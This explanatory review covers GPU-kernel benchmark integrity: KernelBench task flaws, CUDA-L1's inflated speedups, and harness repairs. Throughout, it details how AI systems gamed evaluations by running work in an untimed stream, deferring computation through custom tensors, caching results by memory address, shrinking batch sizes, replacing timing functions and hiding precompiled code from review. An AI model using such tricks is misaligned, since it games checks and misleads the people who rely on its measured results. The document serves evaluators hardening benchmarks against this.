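Sakana AI lists this task as compromised and prints the kernel as an example of exploitation. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same shortcut as an achievement. The paper describes a system that trains a language model to write faster CUDA code, and the system's kernel for this task ran 64 times as fast as the reference. The paper stresses that the kernel cuts the work from O(N²M) to O(NM), where the diagonal has N numbers and the other matrix has N rows and M columns. For N = M = 4,096, that means about 17 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The speedup is far smaller than the 4,096-fold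 saving in arithmetic because GPUs are very good at full matrix multiplication and the fast kernel still has to read and write the whole matrix.

It is reasonable to count this as optimization, because the kernel is correct for any diagonal and any matrix, and switching to it would save time for anyone whose program contains the slow version. The KernelBench paper praised a version of the trick with a 13x speedup. Wiedemann and colleagues add that the comparison is still fair when the baseline is inefficient, and every system is indeed measured against the same slow reference.

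But the speedup is little evidence of skill at writing kernels, because a PyTorch user could get most of it in one line, by multiplying the rows directly, without writing any GPU code. A system that notices this has understood the task, which is useful, but a 64x speedup included in an average looks like evidence of kernel-writing skill. For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12x on the 250 tasks, after fixing a timing exploit, but a median of only 1.42x. As with Sakana AI's 3.13x, a minority of tasks with very large speedups pull the average up.

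Both readings are reasonable, and a benchmark can report both numbers. The 64x speedup is relevant to estimating how much time a system would save on existing code. To compare the system with a competent kernel engineer, evaluators should first replace the reference with the one-line version and then measure the remaining speedup.

Both shortcuts rest on correct algebra, but the softmax task is worse than the diagonal one. The diagonal task's inefficient reference distorts the speedup, but a kernel that scales the wrong row still fails the correctness test. The softmax task's constant answer also distorts the speedup, and a kernel could pass the test even if it got the whole convolution wrong.

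Zhang and colleagues made about the same distinction. They excluded only the three tasks that always give zero, and kept three others where algebra allows speedups of more than 10x but the answer still depends on the input. One of these, Level 2 task 44, takes the mean of a transposed convolution's output. The sum of such an output can be found without doing the convolution. For example, a transposed convolution of the input [1, 2] with the weights [3, 4] gives [3, 10, 8], whose sum, 21, equals (1 + 2) × (3 + 4). If the operation crops the edges of its output, the shortcut needs a correction. A kernel that uses this shortcut does very little work, but it still has to read the input and compute the sum correctly.

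### How KernelBench's makers repaired the tasks

KernelBench version 0.1 repaired the benchmark, with a rule to replace a task only if it was "fundamentally unfixable". It kept some of the tasks that METR had flagged for unusual or redundant operations, if those operations are normal in real use or test a difficult edge case. For example, a softmax over many classes has tiny outputs, but classification models use it.

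In Level 1, they fixed loss functions that had the wrong dimensions or multiplied their inputs by factors that made the result close to zero. They replaced two tasks, the long product and a loss based on cosine similarity.

Level 2 needed changes to the order of operations because some steps cancelled each other out. Some tasks applied a softmax after a global mean, used a convolution to double an image's size just before a pooling step shrank it again, or applied a second normalization that changed nothing. These steps were meant to make the tasks more complex, but a system that detected the redundancy could skip them. The team moved the averaging steps to more sensible places and restored missing layers.

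The recurrent networks in Level 3 now take their hidden state as input and return it as output, so nothing carries over between calls.

The team also changed the size of many tasks. On an H100, dozens of Level 1 and 2 tasks took only microseconds, and much of that could be the fixed time needed to start a kernel. Suppose starting takes 5 microseconds and two kernels then need 8 and 2 microseconds to do the work. The second does the work four times as fast, but the harness measures 13 and 7 microseconds and reports a 1.9x speedup. Version 0.1 aims for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

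However, enlarging a softmax task can push its outputs below the tolerance, because they get smaller as the softmax covers more numbers. Anyone who changes the size of a task should check its outputs again.

Repair keeps the benchmark at 250 tasks, while filtering leaves research teams with different subsets. But scores on the repaired version 0.1 can't be compared with scores on the original, even for a task with the same number. The repairs were also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues still found the three tasks whose output is always zero. They evidently used version 0.1, since their ReLU task has the enlarged input of 1.6 billion numbers.

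### Testing a task before using it

A benchmark's authors can find most tasks of this kind before any AI system sees them. They only need the reference and the harness:

1. Run the reference on several random inputs while keeping the weights fixed. If the outputs differ by less than the tolerance, the answer barely depends on the input.
2. Change the weights as well, including scales and shifts that PyTorch always starts at the same value. This would have shown that task 23 isn't always zero.
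3. Record the smallest and largest output and the spread, both overall and along each axis.
4. Submit some trivial kernels to the real harness. One returns zeros, one returns the reference's output from an earlier input, and one returns a constant halfway between the smallest and largest output. If any of them passes, the task needs repair.
5. Repeat this with larger, smaller and negative inputs, to see whether the answer is constant in general or only on the usual test inputs.

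Step 4, which submits a trivial kernel and checks it with the harness's actual tolerance, is the most informative because summary statistics can miss a bad task or exclude a sound one. If all the outputs lie between 0.500 and 0.515, a test for tiny values won't flag the task, yet a kernel that always returns 0.5075 is within 0.01 of every output. If an output has 10,000 elements, of which one is 0.5 and the rest are 0, its standard deviation is only 0.005, so a test for low spread would exclude the task. But the harness would reject a kernel that returns all zeros, because it fails on the one nonzero element.

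Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic check of this kind on all 250 tasks. They ran each reference with three random seeds on the standard inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, for a total of 3,000 runs. At 15 milliseconds each, these would take 45 seconds of GPU time, not counting setup, and the check is needed only once per version of the benchmark. Only three tasks gave the same output in all 12 runs.

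The check flagged more tasks when it used only the standard inputs, mostly large Level 3 networks whose untrained outputs were extremely small. Zhang and colleagues call these false positives because the outputs changed under at least one of the other distributions. That is correct if the aim is to find formulas that are always constant, but a harness that tests only the standard inputs might still accept a constant output for these networks. Such a harness should either add other inputs or give the networks weights that produce larger outputs.

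These steps miss tasks in which only part of the work is redundant, such as a second normalization that changes nothing. Deleting one operation at a time from the reference and comparing the outputs can find them. If the result stays the same without an operation, a kernel can skip it too. In Level 2 task 13, deleting the transposed convolution would have left every output unchanged, at tanh(1) times the scaling factor.

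## July 2025: computation moved outside the timed interval

The kernels that caused trouble in July 2025 mostly did the work in full and at ordinary speed, but the harness stopped its clock before they finished. They came from CUDA-L1, the system with the 64x shortcut for diagonal matrices. The DeepReinforce team built CUDA-L1 by first teaching a language model to write CUDA code that compiles and runs, then training it by reinforcement learning with the measured speedup as the reward.

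### From 17.7x to 3.12x

In the first abstract, which Hugging Face still displays, Li and colleagues reported a mean speedup of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks on an NVIDIA A100, with a maximum of 449x. They gave no median. Later that month they revised the paper. The mean fell to 3.12x and the maximum to 120x, and the new abstract added the median of 1.42x. The mean fell steeply on other chips too, as a comparison of the first abstract with the revised project page shows:

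| Chip | Mean speedup, first abstract | Mean speedup, revised |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| H100 | 17.8x | 3.85x |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0x | 2.51x |
| L40 | 16.5x | 3.13x |
| H20 | 13.9x | 2.38x |

The revised figure for the H100 is 2.39x in the team's Hugging Face post but 3.85x on the project page.

A harness that stops the clock too early on an A100 also stops it too early on an H100, so repeating the measurement on another GPU with the same harness doesn't reveal the error. The first abstract nonetheless presented the similar results across chips as a sign that the kernels transferred well from one GPU to another.

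Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 kernels (32.8 percent) exploited a flaw in the timing, which led to an overall speedup of 18x. They say they noticed the flaw in their initial implementation, but the 17.7x they first published is so close to 18x that it almost certainly came from the faulty measurement. On the project page, they call these speedups "entirely fake". If the other 168 kernels averaged about 3x, as in the revised results, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50x for the overall mean to reach 18x.

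### How training spread the exploit

One kernel of this kind could be an accident, but with 82 it seems likely that training spread the trick. CUDA-L1's training could have done this in two ways.

The first was the prompt, which showed the model two earlier kernels with their scores. The kernels came from different speed ranges, and faster ranges were more likely to be chosen. The model had to explain why one kernel was faster and then write a better one. If the faster kernel got its score by doing work outside the timed interval, a model that correctly explains the difference has learned the exploit.

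The second was the update of the model itself. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of kernels, and the training compared each kernel's reward r with the rest of its group:

r̂ = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive r̂ makes the model more likely to write such code again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose three legitimate kernels reach 1.0x, 1.1x and 1.2x, and a fourth uses the exploit and reaches 50x. The mean is about 13.3 and the standard deviation about 21.2, so r̂ is +1.73 for the fourth kernel and −0.58, −0.58 and −0.57 for the others. Training therefore penalizes the 1.2x kernel almost as strongly as the 1.0x kernel.

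Li and colleagues later capped the rescaled reward at 1.5 because they regard a 1.5x speedup over PyTorch as significant. But the cap applies after rescaling, so it corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which could be any speedup. In the example above, it would lower the exploit's reward from 1.73 to 1.5, which would still be the highest in the group. The cap keeps a single result from dominating an update, but the harness still has to measure speedups correctly.

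### Work in a second stream

KernelBench timed a kernel with code like this, slightly simplified:

```
start_event.record(main_stream)
model(*inputs)
end_event.record(main_stream)
torch.cuda.synchronize()
```

The first and third lines put the start and end markers in the main stream. The last line makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished the work in every stream.

The weakness is in the third line. If the submission runs its work on a second stream, the main stream has nothing to do between the two markers, so the GPU reaches the end marker almost immediately. The last line waits for the second stream, but by then the GPU has already recorded the end time.

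This would be harder to do by accident in plain CUDA. *CUDA Streams and Events* explains that an operation in CUDA's default stream normally waits for earlier work in other streams to finish, and later work in those streams waits for that operation. PyTorch creates its extra streams with a flag that exempts them from this rule, so the main stream waits for them only if the program explicitly synchronizes them.

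Suppose the reference and the new kernel each take 5 milliseconds, but the new kernel does its work in a second stream. Starting that work takes 0.1 milliseconds.

| Time (ms) | Second stream | Main stream, original code | Main stream, repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | idle | start marker | start marker |
| 0.1 | work begins | end marker: the timer shows 0.1 ms | begins to wait |
| 0.1 to 5.1 | working | idle | waiting |
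| 5.1 | work ends | idle | end marker: the timer shows 5.1 ms |

The original code reports a speedup of 5 / 0.1 = 50x. The repaired code reports 5 / 5.1, or 0.98x, which is correct because the new kernel is slightly slower than PyTorch.

The repair that Li and colleagues made adds a loop before the end marker:

```
for stream in extra_streams:
    main_stream.wait_stream(stream)
end_event.record(main_stream)
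```

The GPU now can't reach the end marker until the work in the other streams is done. The team had timed each candidate for 30 minutes during training, but repeating the measurement could not have revealed an error that was the same in every run.

The loop covers only the streams in the harness's Python list, which won't include any that a submission opens inside its compiled CUDA code. A simpler repair is to make the CPU wait for the whole GPU to finish before recording the end marker. This covers every stream on the device but adds a few microseconds to each measurement. The delay hardly matters for a task that takes 5 milliseconds, but it would distort the timing of one that takes 10 microseconds.

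Extra streams have legitimate uses. A program with two independent 2-millisecond jobs may be able to run them side by side and finish in little more than 2 milliseconds. If the main stream waits for both jobs before the program returns, even the original timing code measures it correctly. The 82 kernels lacked that wait. Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of common hacks includes running work in one stream while the harness times another.

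### Why the output still passed

The correctness test could not catch these kernels because the harness waits for all GPU work to finish before it compares outputs. In the example, the output is incomplete when the timer stops at 0.1 milliseconds but complete when the harness reads it at 5.1 milliseconds. Testing more random inputs or tightening the tolerance would not catch such kernels.

In a real model, the same kernel would produce wrong results as well as run slowly. The next layer normally runs in the main stream, and nothing makes it wait for the second stream. That layer would start at about 0.1 milliseconds and read memory that the kernel had barely begun to fill. Most programs never synchronize the whole GPU between layers, because doing so would lose the time they gain by letting the CPU run ahead.

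A correctness check can also catch work left running in another stream. Right after the submission returns, and before any synchronization, the harness copies the output to another tensor in the main stream. It then waits for the GPU to finish and compares the copy with the expected output. A legitimate kernel passes because its work comes before the copy. A kernel with 5 milliseconds of unfinished work in another stream fails because the copy contains whatever was in memory at the time. The check is less reliable for very short kernels, which might finish before the copy starts, so the corrected timer is still needed.

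### Outputs that compute themselves when compared

A submission can also beat this timer by delaying the computation itself. Take the task of doubling [3, 1, 4, 2] again:

1. The harness starts the clock and calls the submission.
2. The submission returns an object that looks like a tensor with four numbers. In fact it contains only the input and an instruction to double it later.
3. The harness stops the clock after a few microseconds.
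4. In the correctness test, the comparison function asks the object for its numbers. Only now does the object do the doubling, and it supplies [6, 2, 8, 4].
5. The output is right, and the kernel passes.

This is possible because PyTorch lets programmers define their own kinds of tensor and decide what happens when an operation uses one. The feature has many legitimate uses, such as storing numbers in a compressed format.

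This exploit works because the second line of the timing code, `model(*inputs)`, calls the submission and discards the result. Nothing reads the output, so a submission that delays its computation until the output is read can go through all 100 timed runs without doing the computation. Waiting for every stream doesn't prevent this, because no stream has any work to wait for. The kernels with a second stream did do their work in every timed run, but outside the measured interval.

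A kernel that delays its computation until after the timed interval passes the correctness test for the same reason as before, because its values are right when the harness checks them. The harness must also verify that the values exist when the timer stops. A simple way is to accept only an ordinary PyTorch tensor. The check must require that exact type, because a custom subclass of the tensor type would pass a looser check.

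A second option is to copy the output before the end marker into memory that the harness has set aside. The copy forces the computation to happen while the clock is running. For a 4096 by 4096 output in single precision, reading and writing about 67 megabytes takes an H100 at least 0.04 milliseconds. The harness should include the same copy in the reference's time to keep the comparison fair.

### Results stored by memory address

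CUDA-L1 also learned to compute an answer once and reuse it. In the example Li and colleagues give, the kernel gets its input's memory address from PyTorch with `x.data_ptr()` and looks it up in a table of earlier results. If the address is there, the kernel returns the stored result without computing anything.

Caching the result works very well against the timer because KernelBench timed each kernel on one set of inputs. The first warm-up run does the real computation and stores the result, and the other 102 runs only look it up. The stored result is correct because the inputs haven't changed.

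Caching results by memory address should fail when the input changes, because an address identifies a place in memory, not the numbers stored there. Suppose the first input, [3, 1, 4, 2], is at address A. The kernel stores its result, [6, 2, 8, 4], under that address. The harness then deletes the input and draws a new one, [5, 0, 7, 1]. PyTorch reuses freed memory, so the new input may well be placed at address A too. If it is, the kernel finds the stored result and returns [6, 2, 8, 4], although the right answer is [10, 0, 14, 2].

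Li and colleagues explain that a few kernels got through anyway because the test accepts any difference below a threshold, and for some tasks the correct answer varies by less than that. If a task averages a million random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the result is typically within 0.001 or so of zero, and the results for two different inputs typically differ by about 0.0014. KernelBench's tolerance is 0.01, so an answer computed for an earlier input passes for any new input. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it would pass only about 6 percent of the time.

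The kernel can also pass the correctness test whatever the tolerance. If the harness still holds the old input when it creates the new one, the new input gets a different address, so the kernel finds no stored result and computes the right answer. This can happen in every correctness trial, and the kernel can still do almost nothing in the timed runs, where the address stays the same.

The harness therefore writes new random values into the existing input tensor, which keeps the same memory address, between timed runs while the clock is stopped. It also saves some outputs from the timed runs and checks them afterwards. A kernel that looks up a stored answer will then return an outdated one, and the check will catch it as long as the task's outputs for the old and new values differ by more than the tolerance.

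Li and colleagues also instructed the model in the prompt not to cache or reuse earlier results and to execute the code fully on every run. Such an instruction may reduce attempts to cheat, but the model still gets a high reward if it disobeys and nobody notices. The team concluded that changing the prompt was not enough to fix the timing flaw.

Reusing memory can be legitimate. In one of CUDA-L1's showcase examples, a kernel for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the program keeps a fixed block of memory for its input. On each call, it copies the new input into that block and reruns the whole computation.

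### Smaller problems than the task asked for

Some of CUDA-L1's code reduced the size of the problem. Each KernelBench task fixes settings such as the batch size (how many examples the program processes at once) and the dimensions of each layer. Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to write code with lower values for these settings, which made the kernel appear faster because it did less computation.

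The submission is a Python file that can contain its own copies of the settings. Two of the kernels on the team's project page contain such copies, including the batch size. This is a weakness only if some part of the harness reads the settings from the submission instead of the task.

For example, suppose the harness has already timed the reference at 8 milliseconds on a batch of 128, and a submission sets its own batch size to 16. If the harness builds the test inputs from the submitted file, both programs process 16 examples, their outputs agree, and the kernel passes. The kernel takes 1 millisecond, so the harness reports an 8x speedup, even though the kernel would be no faster than the reference on the full batch.

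Lowering the scaling factor, one of the settings on the team's list, would not by itself make a kernel faster, because multiplying by 0.001 takes as long as multiplying by 2. But if the reference used the lower value too, every output would shrink, perhaps to below the tolerance, and a kernel that returned zeros would then pass.

The harness can prevent this by reading every setting from the task file, building both programs and all inputs from those values, and ignoring any settings the submission defines. It should also check that the output has the same shape as the reference's at full size, in both the correctness test and the timed runs. DeepReinforce instructed the model in its prompt to leave the settings unchanged, but that instruction has the same limits as the rule against caching.

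### What outside users found

On the paper's Hugging Face page, a user told Li and colleagues that several people had independently tested some of the kernels and found severe benchmarking errors in every problem they looked at. The user listed missing synchronization of extra streams, as well as kernels that passed the correctness test with results stored during the warm-up but produced wrong results later. Checking outputs from the timed runs would have caught these wrong results.

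Other complaints were about the comparison with the reference. Some kernels turned on PyTorch's built-in performance settings, which the reference left off. Others used CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU jobs once and then replay it with a single call, so the CPU doesn't spend time starting each job. Both methods also work with the reference. The user retested five randomly chosen problems without these advantages and with correct timing, and found speedups below 1.5x on all five.

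Five problems are a small sample, but slightly more than half of the kernels are below 1.5x in the revised figures, so five random ones would all fall below it only about 4 percent of the time. Most likely, removing the CUDA graphs and special settings lowered the speedups further than the timing repair had.

The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization in its published code and added stronger baselines. It also asked for reports of any further problems. The revised mean of 3.12x already appears in the team's opening post in the same discussion.

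The new baselines support the user's point. For a fairer comparison, the team had Claude 4 add CUDA graphs to the references, which worked for 229 of the 250 tasks. Against these, CUDA-L1's median speedup fell from 1.42x to 1.20x, and on Levels 2 and 3 it was only 1.08x. The share of kernels with a speedup above 1.01x fell from 90 percent to 64 percent. The mean speedup fell from 3.12x to 2.81x.

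Li and colleagues report that the LSTM kernel ran 3.4 times as fast as the reference, and that without CUDA graphs none of its other optimizations brought any benefit. On the project page, the reference code returns the hidden states of all six layers, while the new version returns the network's final prediction, which has a different shape. The harness would reject that pair, so the page probably shows the reference for another task.

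None of the three showcase examples on the page contains a newly written CUDA kernel. The diagonal-matrix solution is a single line of PyTorch, and the LSTM solution calls PyTorch's own LSTM. The Scaling Intelligence Lab considers it a common hack to submit code that only calls existing high-level operations.

The third example is the 120x speedup, the highest in the revised results. Its task always outputs zero, for the same reason as task 83 in Level 2. CUDA-L1's solution creates a tensor of zeros when the program loads and returns it on every call. The timing is accurate and the output is correct, so neither the stream repair nor any of the other repairs would stop it. Li and colleagues present the solution as a mathematical insight. Without this result, CUDA-L1's mean speedup on Level 2 would fall from 3.55x to about 2.4x.

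## Independent timing and hardware limits

CUDA-L1's false speedups came from a clock that stopped too early. A harness needs a clock that submitted code cannot influence. It can also calculate the shortest time in which the chip could physically do the job and flag any faster result as suspect.

### A clock the submission cannot change

Most harnesses are Python programs that load the submission into their own process. Python lets code replace almost any function in the same process, so a submission can replace PyTorch's elapsed-time function with one that always returns a tiny number. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents did this on NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 problems taken from real AI models. The harness rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent. Of these, 134 had replaced timing functions, 100 had hidden work in other streams, and 67 had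 stored results and returned them in the timed runs, so about half had cheated on timing. The harness now checks whether the main timing functions are still at the same memory addresses after a submission has run.

A clock in a separate process would be safer, but a program has to record CUDA events in the same process that runs the kernel. *PyGPUBench*, a timing library written with the GPU MODE programming community's competitions in mind, compromises by running the submission in a fresh Python process. It times the submission there with compiled C++ code, which is much harder to tamper with than Python. The timer writes its results to a file whose name it removes before the submission starts, so the submission can't reopen it. The original process, which never runs submitted code, then reads the results.

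The timer and the submission still share memory, so a low-level attack remains possible. The library's documentation describes such an attack as unlikely to come from a language model. That may be optimistic, since Lin and colleagues saw submissions with precompiled machine code hidden in text strings to get past code review.

The original process can't time a single short kernel accurately, but its clock is a good cross-check over many runs. If a kernel's reported time is 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 extra runs should add about a second. If they add 50 seconds, the kernel takes 5 milliseconds, whatever the inner timer shows. The harness only has to subtract the time it spends preparing each run.

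### Warm-up, caches and fresh inputs

The first runs of a kernel are often slow. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a programming guide, describes a matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B200 chip whose measured time was still falling after 50 warm-up calls and had settled by 500. Those calls were very short, and a task that takes 10 milliseconds needs fewer warm-up calls. But the three warm-up runs in the original KernelBench look risky for a task that takes a few microseconds.

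Repetition also makes some kernels look too fast. A GPU keeps recently used data in its fast L2 cache, so when a kernel runs again on the same input, its data may still be there. In *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, a kernel took 0.0095 milliseconds with its data in the cache and 0.0141 milliseconds without. A harness that timed the reference with an empty cache and the submission with a full one would report a speedup of nearly 1.5x for identical code.

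NVIDIA's harness clears the L2 cache before every timed run by writing zeros to a 256-megabyte block of memory. MLC points out that PyTorch's command for emptying its cache doesn't clear the L2 cache, because it only releases unused memory blocks. KernelBench's developers now recommend clearing the L2 cache too. *Benchmarking guide* (PaliC, 2025) also advises taking the median of the runs, which a few outliers barely affect, and waiting for all streams to finish before stopping the clock. A warm cache may be justified if the application reuses its data immediately, as long as both programs are timed that way.

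Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each timed run and move them by 256 bytes to defeat kernels that look up stored answers by memory address. The copy contains the same numbers, so a kernel that ignores the address and returns its last answer would still give the correct output unless the harness also changes the values. Stored results still produced misleading timings in July 2026. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a GPU MODE entry that briefly led a competition with a time of 1.203 milliseconds, about seven times faster than the runner-up. The timer was accurate, but the computation had happened outside the timed interval.

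A chip can slow down as it heats up, which can put the reference at a disadvantage if it always runs second. MLC recommends alternating the order of the runs, and Lin and colleagues also lock the B200's clock rate at 1,500 megahertz.

### CUDA-L1's seven steps

Li and colleagues describe one of the more detailed timing protocols for training a kernel-writing model:

1. Each evaluation has a GPU to itself.
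2. In every round the harness runs both the reference and the new kernel, in random order, and divides one time by the other.
3. It repeats this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. It splits the results into seven buckets and averages each bucket. If the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the measurement.
5. It takes the median of the seven averages.
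6. It rounds towards 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11.
7. If the speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, it repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type. The two results must agree within 10 percent.

The buckets limit the effect of a temporary disturbance. Suppose the seven averages are 1.20, 1.20, 1.21, 1.21, 1.22, 1.22 and 1.36. Their mean is 1.23, but the median is 1.21, which is closer to what the kernel normally achieves.

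These measures protect well against noise, but not against a systematic error such as the one with extra streams, which would affect all seven buckets and the second GPU alike. The seven steps also do not clear the L2 cache or change the inputs between rounds, and a false speedup of 2.5x would usually not trigger the recheck.

Averaging the speedups of individual rounds adds a small bias. If two equally fast programs each take 1 or 2 milliseconds at random, the possible ratios are 1, 2, 0.5 and 1, which average 1.125. Dividing the mean times, as KernelBench does, gives the correct 1.0. With 3 percent noise, the bias is below 0.1 percent, so it matters only when measurements are erratic.

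Having a second person time a kernel with code they wrote themselves is more useful than timing it on a second GPU. Outsiders who took their own measurements found the errors in both Sakana AI's and CUDA-L1's results.

### The shortest possible time

No kernel can run faster than the chip can calculate or move data. The minimum time is

max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

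The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data at once. Scaling Intelligence Lab works this out for multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices on an H100, in the 16-bit number format BF16:

- Each of the 4096² output entries needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the chip's peak of about 990 trillion per second, they take 0.138 milliseconds.
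- The kernel has to read two matrices and write one, at 2 bytes per number, or about 100 megabytes in total. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds.

The limit is therefore 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that finishes in 0.05 milliseconds cannot have done the whole multiplication. Reaching the limit would require perfect use of the chip, so the lab advises a closer look even at kernels that only just reach it.

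The same arithmetic shows how much speedup a task allows. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task reads 1.6 billion single-precision numbers and writes as many, a total of about 12.8 gigabytes, which takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a real speedup can't exceed about 1.8x. A claim of 3x must therefore be wrong, although few people would find it suspicious without this calculation.

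*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports that impossible scores occur in practice, including in live competitions. But a result beyond the hardware limit is not necessarily cheating. The software maker that published Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* measured more than 100 percent of the limit until it cleared the L2 cache.

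### What a hardware limit misses

A slow kernel can skip a lot of work and still take longer than the limit. Suppose a kernel uses 40 percent of the H100's peak rate, so the full multiplication takes 0.35 milliseconds. If it leaves out half the output, it takes 0.17 milliseconds, which is still above the limit of 0.138 milliseconds. Against a good reference that takes 0.20 milliseconds, it would show a believable speedup of 1.15x. The limit catches a kernel that skips half the work only if the full version would have run at more than half the peak rate.

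The limit also depends on the algorithm. Multiplying two lower triangular matrices takes only a sixth of the multiplications needed for full matrices, which lowers the arithmetic limit in the example to about 0.023 milliseconds. A harness that calculated the limit from the reference's full multiplication would flag a correct kernel that takes 0.1 milliseconds as impossibly fast. Even for ordinary matrices, 137 billion operations is not a strict minimum, because Strassen's method from 1969 saves an eighth of the multiplications each time it is applied, although it requires more additions.

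Precision changes the limit even more. In FP32 an H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second, so the same product needs at least 2 milliseconds. In TF32 the limit is about 0.28 milliseconds. Since KernelBench accepts lower precision, a legitimate TF32 kernel could finish in a fifth of the FP32 limit. The evaluator must determine which format the kernel uses, or set the limit for the fastest format that the task allows.

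Whether a timing is possible also depends on the chip. MLC measured 87 microseconds for this same BF16 multiplication on a B200, which would be impossible on an H100.

NVIDIA calculates such limits automatically with a tool called SOLAR, which traces a PyTorch program and counts its operations and memory traffic. The calculation assumes that a kernel can fuse the whole program, and it uses the chip's peak rates at the clock speed of the test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SOLAR uses only the tensors' shapes, not their values, so it doesn't account for a matrix that is mostly zeros. They therefore treat a runtime below the limit as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit, which seems right.

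For large tasks, the limit is often too low to help much in detecting cheats. *SOLAR* (2026) compares PyTorch's running times on KernelBench with the calculated limits. The geometric mean of the possible speedup is 4.3x on Level 1, 21.6x on Level 2 and 54.6x on Level 3. A real kernel is unlikely to run a whole network at the limit, but a false speedup of 20x on a typical Level 3 task would still pass the check.

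### Start-up time and very short tasks

Kernelboard (2026), GPU MODE's competition site, published measurements showing that start-up time can dominate the running time of a short kernel. A matrix multiplication kernel that divides its output into tiles took 19.55 microseconds with one tile and 21.86 with 120. Since 120 times the work added only 12 percent to the running time, a kernel with much faster arithmetic would have been hardly any faster overall.

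The same problem led Scaling Intelligence Lab, which makes KernelBench, to enlarge the benchmark's shortest tasks in version 0.1. The ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, so 10 microseconds of fixed overhead would fall from 77 percent of the measurement to 0.14 percent. Summing a tensor along one dimension went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds, and a batch of matrix multiplications went from 0.104 to 8.47 milliseconds.

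Tasks can't always be enlarged, because real models also run many short kernels. An AI agent exploited the timing of short kernels in a GPU MODE competition. The harness called each kernel 15 times on different inputs and divided the total time by 15. The agent's submission recorded the 15 inputs in an early pass, later solved all 15 problems in a single launch, and did no GPU work in the other 14 calls. For the smallest problem, one call normally took 18.75 microseconds. The combined launch took 72.51 microseconds, which the harness reported as 4.83 microseconds per call, a speedup of 3.9x.

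The GPU did all the arithmetic, but it incurred the start-up overhead once instead of 15 times. A real program that needs each result before it can make the next call would gain nothing. In the largest test case, where a call took about 55 microseconds, combining the problems would have saved only about 7 percent, and the agent's code did not combine them.

*Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, proposed by nataliakokoromyti in February 2026, times every call separately and waits for the GPU between calls. When another contributor, G-structure, tried this on a legitimate kernel, the measured time rose from about 23 to 266 microseconds, so most of the measured time came from the harness's own waiting.

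G-structure suggested a check with less overhead. When a call returns, the harness combines a random sample of the output's numbers into a fingerprint, and repeats this after all 15 calls. If the fingerprint has changed, the submission filled in the output after the call returned. With this check, the same kernel's measured time was 26.6 microseconds.

The fingerprint would miss a kernel that does all the work in the first call, so the harness also has to hide later inputs until the calls that use them. *PyGPUBench* stores them in memory that PyTorch doesn't track and copies them back just before the launch. It leaves wrong numbers in fewer than 1 percent of positions until the last moment, so a kernel that starts early gets a wrong answer. The library starts checking the output in random order as soon as the kernel ends, which makes it hard for work in another stream to finish undetected.

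Another way to deal with start-up time is to remove it for both programs. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes doing this by timing with CUDA graphs. The harness also records which timing method it used for each program and treats a speedup as suspect if the methods differ. Without this check, if the reference took 20 microseconds, including 10 of start-up, and the harness then timed the same code as a graph, it could report a 2x speedup.

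### Choosing what to beat

An accurately measured speedup can still mislead if the reference is slow, as with the diagonal matrix. KernelBench's usual reference is PyTorch in "eager" mode, which runs each operation separately as the program reaches it. A user can often get a faster program without writing a kernel. For example, torch.compile translates the whole program before running it and can fuse operations, and its "reduce-overhead" mode is meant to cut the overhead of each call. CUDA graphs are another option.

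Li and colleagues compared CUDA-L1's kernels with all of these on an A100. The median speedups were:

| Baseline | All tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch eager | 1.42x | 1.28x | 1.39x | 1.94x |
| torch.compile | 1.72x | 1.99x | 1.55x | 1.68x |
| torch.compile, reduce-overhead | 1.67x | 2.29x | 1.54x | 1.13x |
| CUDA graphs | 1.20x | 1.38x | 1.08x | 1.08x |

CUDA-L1 shows larger speedups over torch.compile than over eager mode on Levels 1 and 2, so compiling made many of the references slower. This is probably because compiled code adds overhead to every call, which takes up a larger share of the runtime on short tasks. On the complete networks of Level 3, torch.compile's reduce-overhead mode erased most of CUDA-L1's advantage.

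None of the four baselines is the fastest on every task, so a developer who reports only one can choose whichever makes the kernel look best. It would be fairer to time all four on each task and compare the kernel with the fastest. CUDA-L1's median speedup would then be at most 1.20x on the 229 tasks that have a CUDA graph version.

NVIDIA's benchmark separates the two jobs of the reference. A plain PyTorch program defines the right answer, and a faster program, which AI agents wrote and NVIDIA keeps private, sets the time to beat. The score also takes the hardware limit into account:

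S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the kernel's time, T_b is the baseline's time, and T_SOL is the hardware limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it reaches the limit. A slow baseline can't produce a score of 50 or 100. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit.

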